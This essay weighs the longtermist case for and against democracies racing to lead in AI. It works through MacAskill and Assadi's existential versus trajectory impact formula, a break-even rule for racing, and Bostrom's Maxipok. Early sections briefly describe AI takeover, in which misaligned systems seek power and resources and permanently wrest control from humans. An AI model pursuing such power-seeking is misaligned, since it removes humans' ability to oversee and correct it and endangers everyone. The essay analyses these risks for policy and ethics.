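# Extinction Risk Versus Whose Values Prevail: The Longtermist Case For and Against Racing to Lead in AI

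## The question and the ideas behind it

A state that can build very advanced AI has to choose how fast to build it. Speeding up makes it more likely that the state gets there before its rivals and that its own values shape what follows. Slowing down gives engineers and governments more time to make the technology safe, which makes humanity more likely to survive. Some measures help with both. For example, a laboratory that keeps spies away from its models protects its lead and also keeps a dangerous system from careless users. The choice is hard when a state can improve its odds of winning only by worsening everybody's odds of surviving. How much of humanity's chance of survival should someone give up for a better chance of winning, if they care about all people equally, including those not yet born?

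The states in question are mostly the United States and China. They might race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking, or towards superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define an actor as racing when its main aim in developing AI is to get there before others. Such an actor will avoid slowing itself down, try to slow its competitors, and accept some loss of safety in exchange for speed.

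### Whose welfare counts, and for how long

The impartial view is a moral standpoint that gives equal weight to everyone's welfare, whatever their nation or time of birth. A child in Chengdu counts as much as a child in Chicago, and so does a child who will live in either city three thousand years from now. Longtermism adds that if civilisation lasts, nearly everyone who will ever live is still to come, so effects on the far future are a key moral consideration today. Strong longtermism makes them the most important one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that many moral views besides utilitarianism lead to strong longtermism. This view changes how the AI race looks because it treats a tyranny that never falls as much worse than one that falls after fifty years, while someone who cares only about the next fifty years would see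 the two as equally bad.

The usual fear about hurrying AI development is AI takeover, in which systems with goals their makers did not intend permanently take control from humans. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to seek them. Humans might or might not survive a takeover.

The fear about losing the race is that the wrong people will win, but this matters for the far future only if their victory leads to both a decisive strategic advantage and lock-in. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and power large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Without it, other countries can recover from losing, since together they can resist the winner and perhaps catch up. Lock-in is an event after which some feature of the world, such as its ruling values, is very unlikely ever to change. Without it, a winner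 might dominate the world for a century and perhaps do terrible harm, but the long-term future would still be undecided after the winner fell.

### Catastrophe without extinction

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives two examples of existential catastrophes in which humanity survives. In one, a stable totalitarian regime rules the whole world forever. In the other, a superintelligent AI takes over, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans alive in the way that humans keep giant pandas.

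So a person who wants above all to avoid existential catastrophe does not yet know whether to race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that by racing a liberal state raises the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 13% and lowers the chance of a permanent world tyranny from 8% to 3%. The total chance of existential catastrophe falls from 18% to 16%, even though takeover is more likely. If the chance of tyranny falls only to 6%, the total rises to 19%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Following it would mean racing in the first case and holding back in the second.

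Adding the chances of the catastrophes together also treats them as equally bad. Unlike extinction, tyranny leaves people alive, and their lives could be better or much worse than not existing. The total also leaves out any victory by a rival that would be disappointing but not catastrophic, such as one that leads to a stable, fairly prosperous regime that is much less free than it might have been.

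### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American victory in 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He uses the Gulf War as his model. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead, and the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of military research in a few years. He expects the advantage to be large enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them.

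Most of that is about national power, but the part about dictators bears on the far future. Past dictatorships depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders or join a coup, and robots that always obey would remove that weakness. Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he wants to keep the competition and experiment through which societies correct their mistakes. This differs from the usual patriotic claim to know best, and someone with no particular fondness for America could accept it.

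He agrees that a close race is dangerous. He thinks a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let it use some of that time for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical point. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", since each side would fear that the other was secretly breaking it, and he would offer China a deal only once an American victory was certain. His plan for both safety and security is therefore to win by a wide margin, and it works only if the leader has that margin and uses it for safety. He also has a financial interest in the matter. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that shortly after publishing he launched a hedge fund, which invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is said to manage over $1.5 billion.

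Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar case throughout 2026, though his position changed noticeably between January and December. He began the year warning of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party and second most about democracies with advanced AI, because tools that need so few people to run them could let a government get around its own constitutional limits. He also listed AI companies as a concern. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and require every member to reject AI-powered repression. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

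By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as their makers intend. He proposed starting with outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking whatever coordination with authoritarian governments proved possible. He expected that the leading companies could do this without giving up the American lead.

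That last condition has held. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), Amodei wrote on 6 December that the American industry should not pause on its own. He rated the chance of China joining a global pause as "very low", adding "but we should try". He thought it more realistic that democracies would slow down and constrain China through export controls, while China limited its own development because AI also threatens the Party. Whether this still counts as racing is arguable, since he wants to go slower but will not give up the lead to do so.

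Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has moved in the same direction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite him alongside Amodei for the view that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. In a submission to the Trump administration, OpenAI said the right policies would let "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevail over the Communist Party's version. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission. Then in September, the heads of other large AI companies joined Amodei's call within two days of its publication, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. The Express Tribune lists Altman among those who endorsed the essay. The two best-known executives who want democracies to reach AGI first now also say that AI is advancing too fast.

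At the end of 2026, the United States leads China in AI by months rather than years. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The gap in chips is far wider. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and lobbies for tighter controls on them, so it is not a neutral source. But even Anthropic describes a lead of 12 to 24 months as something the United States might still secure, so the two-year lead in Aschenbrenner's plan does not exist yet.

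### The case against racing

Critics of racing point out that it endangers the winner as well as the loser, since both would be threatened by an AI that escaped its makers' control or by a war that one side started to keep the other from reaching AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes such disasters more likely, and that solving alignment would prevent only some of them. Alignment would not stop a preventive war, for instance, or keep a malicious group from misusing a perfectly obedient system.

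They also doubt that winning the race is worth as much as the racers think. A very advanced AI would surely dominate a country with today's systems, but a rival in a race would be only slightly behind. To dominate that rival, the leader may need to be fifteen steps ahead rather than one. A rival who is falling behind can also steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it, and current security at AI companies would not keep out a determined state.

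A state that races to lead in AI gives its rival a reason to race too, and may create the opponent it feared. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps one nation takes in self-defence look like aggression to another. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for leaving this idea out. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a true race between states had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models.

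The Chinese evidence mostly fits this. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Several Chinese executives say they want AGI, but they have much less money behind them. The laboratory Zhipu AI has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. All this counts against the view that China is already racing to build AGI. It is weaker evidence about what China would do if AGI looked close, and the argument in Situational Awareness rests on a forecast that the Party would then "wake up" and mobilise.

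Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, takes a position between the camps. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in and for how long. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. This complicates the case for winning, because more powerful AI would make victory more valuable but also make it less certain that the human victor would benefit.

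### National interest and the good of the world

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two claims that can support "We should race." The self-interested claim is that a country should race because a rival's decisive strategic advantage would be bad for that country. The moral claim is that the country should race because its victory would be much better for the world, for example because liberal democracies are less likely to abuse such power.

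The self-interested argument requires no view about whose values are better. An official in Beijing could make it equally well by swapping the names of the countries. An impartial person therefore needs the moral argument to decide which side to hope for, and still more to decide whether either side may risk the lives of people in Brazil or Nigeria who have no part in the contest.

Public statements tend to mix self-interested and moral reasons. Aschenbrenner gives a self-interested reason when he calls AGI a challenge to American national security, and a moral one when he defends the ability of societies to correct their mistakes. Anthropic gives a moral reason when it says that powerful AI arriving under authoritarian leadership would probably go worse "for those regimes' own citizens or anyone else".

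Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum direct their paper at the self-interested argument for racing and say that the same objections undermine the moral one. That step is less secure than they make it sound, because counting future generations raises the stakes on both sides. Both extinction and a rival's permanent rule become far worse, since the first would prevent all later lives and the second would govern them. A race could therefore be a bad bet for the citizens of the country that runs it but a good one for humanity, if a liberal victory improved the long future enough. It could also be a bet that a government would take for its own people but an impartial person would refuse. Whether the moral argument succeeds depends on how much racing changes the chance of survival and how much better the future would be with one winner than with the other.

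## The comparison as a formula

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives a formula that separates the two effects of a choice like racing. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and let K be the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the overall expected value of the future is P times K. For example, a 90% chance of a future worth 100 has an expected value of 90.

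Now compare an action x with a baseline b, which in their paper means wasting whatever time or money one controls. The action changes the expected value of the future by $P_xK_x - P_bK_b$. MacAskill and Assadi split this into two parts:

$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

They call the first part the action's existential impact, which is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by what the future would have been worth under the baseline. The second part, the trajectory impact, is the change in how good a surviving future is, multiplied by $P_x$, the chance that there will be one. This factor is included because better values do no good if the world has ended. Multiplying out both parts gives $P_xK_b$ once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and the two parts add up exactly to the total.

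### A safer choice that makes the future worse

MacAskill and Assadi use an imaginary case, Strong World Government, to show that the safest option is not always the best one. In it, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

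If the value of the future without a world government is 1, and other risks are ignored, the existential impact of forming the government is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or 0.01. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The total is −0.04, so forming the government minimises extinction risk but makes the future worse in expectation. It would be the right choice only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

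Maxipok also recommends the world government, because a 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe. In the discussion under *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, one commenter replied that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, which can survive a counterexample, and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. That seems fair, because an invented case with invented numbers can't show how often safety and the quality of the future conflict. But the case for racing is that they do conflict in AI, so deciding whether to race requires calculating the effect on both.

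### Fitting the formula to the race

Let racing be the action and restraint the baseline. Restraint here means the liberal state develops AI only as fast as it safely can, even if a rival may get there first.

Because the definition of catastrophe includes a permanent world tyranny, the main danger of racing and its main benefit would both appear as changes in P, and the formula would mix the two things it is supposed to separate. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) uses a similar formula and has the same problem. It counts a future as a failure to survive if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100% is the best feasible future. Some human coups therefore count as failures to survive, while others only reduce the value of surviving, which the *Supplement* acknowledges can be unintuitive.

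For the race, the formula is clearer if P is the chance of avoiding extinction and AI takeover, and K includes every authoritarian future, however bad. The total stays the same because each possible future keeps its probability and value, but people have to say how bad they think an authoritarian future would be.

In the earlier example, racing raised the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 13% but cut the chance of permanent tyranny from 8% to 3%. Suppose a future without either disaster is worth 1, takeover is worth 0, and tyranny is worth V. Restraint is then worth 0.82 + 0.08V and racing is worth 0.84 + 0.03V, so racing is better only if V is below 0.4. Someone who thinks life under the tyranny would be half as valuable as life without it should therefore choose restraint, even though racing makes an "existential catastrophe" less likely.

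The next step is to break K down by who wins. Let q be the chance that the liberal state leads, assuming humanity survives. Let $V_L$ be the expected value of the future if it does, and $V_A$ the expected value if its authoritarian rival leads. Then:

$$K = qV_L + (1-q)V_A$$

Both values are averages over possible outcomes, so $V_L$ includes the chance that the liberal state wins and then becomes a tyranny, and $V_A$ includes the chance that the authoritarian state wins and then becomes freer.

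Some models of the race don't give defeat its own value. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats conquest by a rival as just as bad as a nuclear war or an AI takeover. The paper calls this unrealistic, because states "would likely prefer to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs". It says that correcting the assumption could make racing more tempting in some cases, presumably because a state that abandons an agreement risks defeat. In the comparison here, treating defeat as less bad makes restraint look better instead, because restraint is what exposes the liberal state to defeat.

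### The break-even rule

Racing is the better choice if $P_{\text{race}}K_{\text{race}}$ is larger than $P_{\text{restraint}}K_{\text{restraint}}$. As long as both values of K are positive, that is the same as saying:

$$\frac{P_{\text{restraint}} - P_{\text{race}}}{P_{\text{restraint}}} < \frac{K_{\text{race}} - K_{\text{restraint}}}{K_{\text{race}}}$$

The left side is the share of humanity's chance of survival that racing takes away. If racing lowers the chance from 90% to 81%, that share is a tenth. The right side is the tolerable loss, the largest share worth giving up.

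Suppose racing raises the liberal state's chance of leading from 0.5 to 0.8, and a liberal victory has a value of 1. The tolerable loss then depends only on the value of a rival's victory. The last column of the table gives the chance of survival below which racing stops being worthwhile, assuming a 90% chance of survival under restraint.

| Value if the rival leads ($V_A$) | K with restraint | K with racing | Tolerable loss | Lowest acceptable chance of survival |
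| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 6% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 17% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 33% | 60% |
| −1 | 0 | 0.60 | 100% | 0% |

Consider a race that would cut the chance of survival from 90% to 80%, a relative loss of 11%. If $V_A$ is 0.8, the existential impact is −0.09 and the trajectory impact is only +0.048, so the state should hold back. If $V_A$ is 0.1, the impacts are −0.055 and +0.216, so it should race. Two people who agree on how dangerous the race is and who would win it could therefore still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about $V_A$.

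In the bottom row, a rival's victory is as bad as a liberal victory is good. Restraint gives an even chance of each, so it is worth zero on average, the same as extinction, and racing is better if it leaves any chance of survival. If $V_A$ falls below −1, restraint is worse in expectation than extinction. If it falls below −4, racing is too, and the rule no longer applies, because a person who believed this would have reason to want a lower chance of survival. Requiring K to be positive rules out such cases. Forethought makes the same assumption about the value of surviving.

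Because the rule is proportional, racing can multiply a small risk by a surprisingly large factor and still be justified. In the top row, where a rival's victory would be four-fifths as good as a liberal one, if restraint carries a 1% risk of extinction or takeover, racing could raise the risk to about 7% and still break even. A sevenfold increase in the danger is alarming, but it does not by itself show that racing is wrong. If the chance of survival under restraint is only 50%, racing could lower it to 47% at most before failing the same test, so people who already expect disaster should accept fewer extra percentage points of risk.

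The same arithmetic applies to the value of the future. Forethought gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but can expect to reach only 10% of the best feasible value if it does. Adding one percentage point to the value then does eight times as much good as adding one percentage point to the chance of survival. In a passage that appears in *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill says that, on those numbers, raising the value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. Both changes multiply the expected value of the future by 1.25. This is why a modest-looking improvement in K can outweigh a large change in P, though such an improvement may be hard to achieve.

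The result also depends heavily on how much racing changes the odds of winning. If $V_A$ stays at 0.1 but racing raises q from 0.5 to only 0.55, the tolerable loss drops from 33% to about 8%. If the rival speeds up in response and q stays at 0.5, the tolerable loss is zero, because racing then brings no benefit to offset any added danger.

The risk a state can justify also depends on its starting odds. With $V_A$ still at 0.1, a liberal state that can raise its chance of leading from 0.1 to 0.4 could justify giving up 59% of the chance of survival. One that can raise it from 0.7 to 1 could justify giving up only 27%, although both gain thirty percentage points. The second state was already likely to win, so the same gain improves the expected future by a smaller proportion. Since the United States is ahead in AI, its position is probably closer to the second case. Americans who stress the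 strength of their country's lead when arguing for racing therefore weaken the case for taking risks to extend it.

### Why the size of the future cancels out

The tolerable loss does not depend on how large the future could be. If $V_L$ and $V_A$ are both multiplied by a trillion, both values of K also grow a trillion times. When $V_A$ is a tenth of $V_L$, the tolerable loss is still 0.27 trillion divided by 0.82 trillion, or 33%. Longtermists often stress the size of the future, but size alone does not make extinction outweigh everything else, because the loss from extinction and the loss from permanent rule by the wrong government grow by the same factor.

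The philosopher Toby Ord reaches this result with a graph of how much value humanity produces at each moment. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, which equals the curve's average height times its length. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* defines an enhancement as a change that raises the whole curve by a fixed percentage. Better values might do this if they became locked in. Reducing a near-term existential risk has almost the same effect on the expected area. If the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, the expected value of the future is multiplied by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. A 2% enhancement would therefore do more good than that reduction in risk, whether humanity lasts a million years or a trillion.

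Getting the benefits of AI sooner is too small a gain to justify much extra risk of extinction. Ord calls this an advancement, since it moves the whole curve earlier without making it permanently higher. In a future of a million years, if humanity spends most of that time on a high plateau, bringing progress forward by one year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Someone who takes the long view should therefore give up almost no safety to have new medicines a year earlier. A winner with better values could matter far more, because the effect might last for the whole million years.

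The cancellation requires the future to be about equally large whoever wins. On a moral view that values a civilisation in proportion to its size, a liberal civilisation that settled the galaxy would be worth vastly more than an authoritarian one that stayed on Earth, so $V_A$ would be close to zero. But even if $V_A$ were zero, the tolerable loss in the example would be 37.5%, not much above the 33% for a rival whose victory is worth a tenth as much as a liberal one. Only a rival's victory that was worse than extinction could justify a larger loss in this example.

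### What the rule assumes

The rule uses one chance of survival for racing and another for restraint, and assumes that neither depends on which state wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) drops this assumption. In its two-player model, the chance of a safe outcome depends on the winner's strategy, and a winner that raced has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If one state would build AI more safely than the other, the formula needs a separate chance of survival for each possible winner.

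Another assumption is that extinction and AI takeover are both worth zero. For extinction, this is mostly a choice of zero point, but for takeover it is a claim about what the AI systems would do and whether their existence would have any value. Ord thinks a small error here matters little, because preventing a catastrophe that left a tenth of the future's value would be worth only 10% less than preventing one that left none. Giving both extinction and takeover a value of 0.1 in the example would raise the tolerable loss from 33% to 37.5% when $V_A$ is also 0.1.

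The result depends much more on the assumption that the winner's values last as long as civilisation does. A rival might instead rule for a thousand years of a million-year future, with history then continuing as it would have after a liberal victory. Even if those thousand years are worth only a tenth as much as they would have been, the future loses less than a thousandth of its value, so the tolerable loss falls from 33% to under 0.03%. The length of the future no longer cancels out, because extinction would destroy the whole future, while the rival's victory would affect only a small part of it.

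Changing P while leaving $V_L$ and $V_A$ alone also assumes that the risk of catastrophe is unrelated to how good the future would otherwise be. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, the future reaches 19% of its best feasible value and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, the figures are 1% and 38%. Nearly all preventable catastrophes then happen in the badly run world, so the futures saved are worth on average 1.9% of the best feasible value, compared with 10% for the two worlds together. If racing adds danger mainly in badly run worlds, it destroys less value than the rule implies. The pattern could also be reversed, since unusually efficient AI might make takeover more likely while also making a good future better. Forethought finds the first pattern more plausible but admits that this is debatable.

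Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, also raises the possibility that there is no number to put into the formula for K. Under some probability distributions, extreme outcomes are large and likely enough that the average never settles on a value. He argues that the evidence plausibly supports such a distribution for humanity's future. If so, no real option is better than any other for an impartial person who adds up value and relies on expected value alone. That would remove both the case for racing and the case for restraint.

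The formula also leaves out moral considerations other than how good the outcome is. Ord says the same of his own framework, which leaves out personal freedoms and unbreakable rules. A race could pass the break-even test and still be wrong if no state has the right to risk the lives of people who never agreed to it.

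## Whether survival outweighs everything else

The break-even rule needs a value for a rival's victory, which nobody can measure. If survival outweighed everything else, a state could choose the safest course without that value. Bostrom made the best-known argument for a view close to this.

### From wasted starlight to Maxipok

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" argues that a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare and has no aversion to risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four," ahead of speeding up technology. Delay still matters, because stars are burning energy that could support people. Bostrom estimated that humanity loses at least a hundred trillion potential lives for every second it puts off settling the galaxies around us. But galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone can cause last years or decades,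 so even a long delay would lose only a minute fraction of the lives that extinction would rule out. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now usually use the phrase for the value lost if expansion fails or is flawed, whereas Bostrom used it for the value lost through delay. Under the current usage, a tyranny that settled the galaxy on schedule might count as enormous waste, even though it would not count as waste in Bostrom's sense.

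In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom estimated how many future lives are at stake. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there will be $10^{16}$ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives. He put the number of possible lives at $10^{52}$ if humanity also settles space and creates digital minds. He used these figures to support Maxipok, a principle that puts avoiding existential catastrophe first, though he called it at best a rule of thumb because there are other moral ends.

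These numbers are a strong argument against hurrying for its own sake. They are much less useful for judging whether to hurry in order to win, because they compare catastrophe with delay and with ordinary good deeds, but not with a permanently worse future.

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that the future could be vast and that its long-term potential matters most. But he rejected the conclusion that the best action is therefore the one that most reduces existential risk, because smaller events can also set the path of history. The American Constitution, for example, came out of deliberation among a particular group of men, could easily have been different, and is now hard to change. Extinction would be far worse than a social norm that made the future a millionth less good, but effort spent on changing the norm could still do more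 good.

In an email that Beckstead published, Bostrom replied that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it amounts only to "do what is best" and the philosopher has achieved "perfect sterility". He thought existential risk was a useful concept to the extent that likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. Extinction fits that picture, and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. But he allowed that global values might vary more or less continuously, and that the long-term outcome might vary with them. This is a large concession, because the moral case for racing is about which values prevail.

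### Why the rule needs two clusters

*Beyond Existential Risk* turns Bostrom's remark into a definition of Dichotomy, the claim that possible futures fall almost entirely into two clusters, one near zero value and one very high, and that nothing we do can move a future between them into the middle of the range. If Dichotomy holds, the only way to improve the long-term future is to shift probability from the bad cluster to the good one, which is what Maxipok recommends. MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions that they regard as innocuous, that people can change the total chance of catastrophe and that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters. If futures are instead spread across the whole range, an action can do a great deal of good without changing the chance of catastrophe, and following Maxipok would mean overlooking it.

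But Dichotomy does not specify which cluster a rival's victory would lead to. Suppose a future in the good cluster is worth 1, and humanity reaches it 60% of the time if the liberal state leads and 30% of the time if the rival does. Then $V_L$ is 0.6 and $V_A$ is 0.3. In the running example, where racing raises the liberal state's chance of leading from 0.5 to 0.8, the tolerable loss is 17%. The tolerable loss would be the same if every liberal future were worth exactly 0.6 and every authoritarian one exactly 0.3. For survival to outweigh who wins, the winner must also make little difference to which cluster humanity ends up in. The three arguments for Dichotomy differ a good deal on this.

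### If surviving societies converge on the good

One argument is that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might keep improving until it achieved 90%, while a worse one would drift towards achieving none. The argument compares good societies to planets. A passing object is either pulled in by a planet's gravity or escapes it, and does not stay suspended halfway.

In the most extreme version of convergence, nearly every surviving civilisation ends up in the same place. Racing to decide the winner would then be pointless, and the tolerable loss would be zero. In the version with a threshold, the tolerable loss depends on where the threshold lies. If both states are above it, and the rival's future is worth 0.9 to the liberal state's 1, the tolerable loss is about 3%. If only the liberal state is above it, $V_A$ is close to zero and the tolerable loss is 37.5%. So someone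 who believes in convergence can still have strong reasons to race if they think authoritarian rule would keep a civilisation from ever starting to converge.

MacAskill and Assadi test convergence with an immortal dictator who holds all the power in the world. No competitor can force this ruler to change, so convergence requires the dictator both to discover what is good and to act on it. The dictator might discover it and not care. Even if moral knowledge always motivated people, a dictator who liked things as they were could avoid the arguments, or commit the state's resources to the original plan before hearing them. The case is extreme, but convergence has to hold for cases like it. Ordinary societies could also fail to converge, by making moral mistakes, by preferring their own interests, or by being unable to undo what earlier generations decided. People who understood that cultural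 evolution was pushing everyone to one outcome could coordinate against it.

There is a cleverer argument for convergence, which needs only a faint concern for morality. Suppose people's preferences are quasilinear, meaning that they fit the form

$$U = f(x) + g(y)$$

where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral goods. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while units of y go on adding about the same amount. To take invented numbers, let a ruler's utility be $100\ln x + 0.001y$. An extra unit of self-interested spending is worth 100/x, which drops below 0.001 once x passes 100,000. A ruler with a hundred million units would keep 100,000 and spend the other 99.9% on moral goods, despite hardly caring about them. The resources of space would make future rulers far richer than that. If this is right, it hardly matters who wins, so long as the winner isn't wholly indifferent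 to morality.

But preferences that can never be fully satisfied need not be good ones. Some people might want to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive can achieve that, but a thousand people who all want it can compete without limit. Moral preferences can also be mistaken, and MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future spent building endless temples to a favoured god. One critic, replying to *Against Maxipok*, points out that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should move closer to agreement as they share evidence and arguments. That seems plausible for such people, but it does not apply to rulers who want some particular thing and call it right, and both liberal and authoritarian states have produced many of those.

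### If value has a low ceiling

Another argument holds that a near-best future is easy to reach because goodness has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people at any time, free and at peace, on an Earth where nature has recovered. Most people would not give up this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. That suggests the utopia already has a good part of all possible value.

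One way to formalise this view is to pass total wellbeing through a function that flattens out, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Suppose total wellbeing is 6 if the liberal state leads and 3 if the rival does. Halving total wellbeing then lowers the value of the future by only half of one percent, from tanh(6) = 0.99999 to tanh(3) = 0.995. The tolerable loss in the running example drops from 17% to about 0.15%. Survival most clearly outweighs victory on this view, provided the rival's subjects have lives well worth living.

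However, the ceiling must be low enough for most futures to come near it and high enough that the present world hasn't, or there would be little left to gain from surviving. Philosophers can have good technical reasons to want a ceiling, since it removes the undefined averages that Wilkinson worries about, but those reasons don't determine how high it is. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, made this point in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. If the ceiling is high enough, some achievable futures are still many orders of magnitude better than others.

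If value has a ceiling and depends on all the wellbeing in the universe, then what we ought to do now also depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were and whether distant aliens are flourishing. If there are a great many aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range the curve relating wellbeing to value is almost a straight line. Halving humanity's wellbeing would then again remove about half of humanity's contribution, and the tolerable loss would return to roughly 17%. MacAskill and Assadi add that badness seems to have no matching limit, in which case a small chance of a hellish future could outweigh everything good about surviving.

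In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill was less comfortable than the paper might suggest with the view that value is proportional to size. On that view, a 10% chance of a common-sense utopia twenty times as large, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of an ordinary one. He found that choice problematic, but he also called views on which extra size adds less and less value "really problematic", and said he had no positive view he was excited about. Basing a decision about racing on either view alone would be rash.

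### If the best is far better than the rest

The remaining argument for Dichotomy, which needs neither convergence nor a ceiling, is that the best way to use matter and energy may produce vastly more value than almost anything else a civilisation is likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical good "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever computing material yields the most pleasure per joule. On their precise definition, the likely uses of resources that have positive value but fall short of the best would average less than a thousandth of valorium's value. A civilisation that doesn't make valorium would then be nearly worthless compared with one that does, even if its people are free and content.

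A prosperous democracy that spread through the galaxy and never found valorium might be worth about as little as its authoritarian rival. The race can still matter, because the break-even rule depends on the ratio between the two values. Suppose a liberal victory leads to valorium 2% of the time, a rival's victory 1% of the time, and every other future is worth a thousandth of the best. The liberal future is then worth about 0.021 and the authoritarian one about 0.011. The tolerable loss is 16%, even though almost every future is a near-total failure. If neither state had any chance of finding valorium, the comparison would depend on the ordinary differences between them. This view does change which goals are worth fighting for, since raising the chance of valorium from 2% to 4%, whoever wins, would do more good than winning.

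There is little evidence that value is so lopsided. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments that came with his epilepsy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, the sensation of light, sound or weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too. Both could be true if the law holds within each kind of experience and the kinds differ enormously. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, yet either may be far better than eating ice cream.

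People's choices count somewhat against it. Ten years as good as the best moments of your life seem better than three days of the best possible experience followed by nothing much for the rest of the ten years. But we did not evolve to be happy, so we may be bad at imagining how good the best experiences could be. MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic, but they warn against inferring that nearly all likely arrangements of matter are worthless because nearly all possible ones are. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, yet car companies make working cars.

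### Divided futures and divided opinions

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of the future. If those who want valorium control 30% of the resources, the future is worth about 30% of the best one, and that share could as easily be 10% or 70%. A single person could also split their resources between valorium and other things. MacAskill and Assadi regard this as one of their two most general objections to Dichotomy, because it also applies if some societies converge on the good and others don't. Giving people with better values a slightly larger share therefore makes the future slightly better, even if it prevents no catastrophe.

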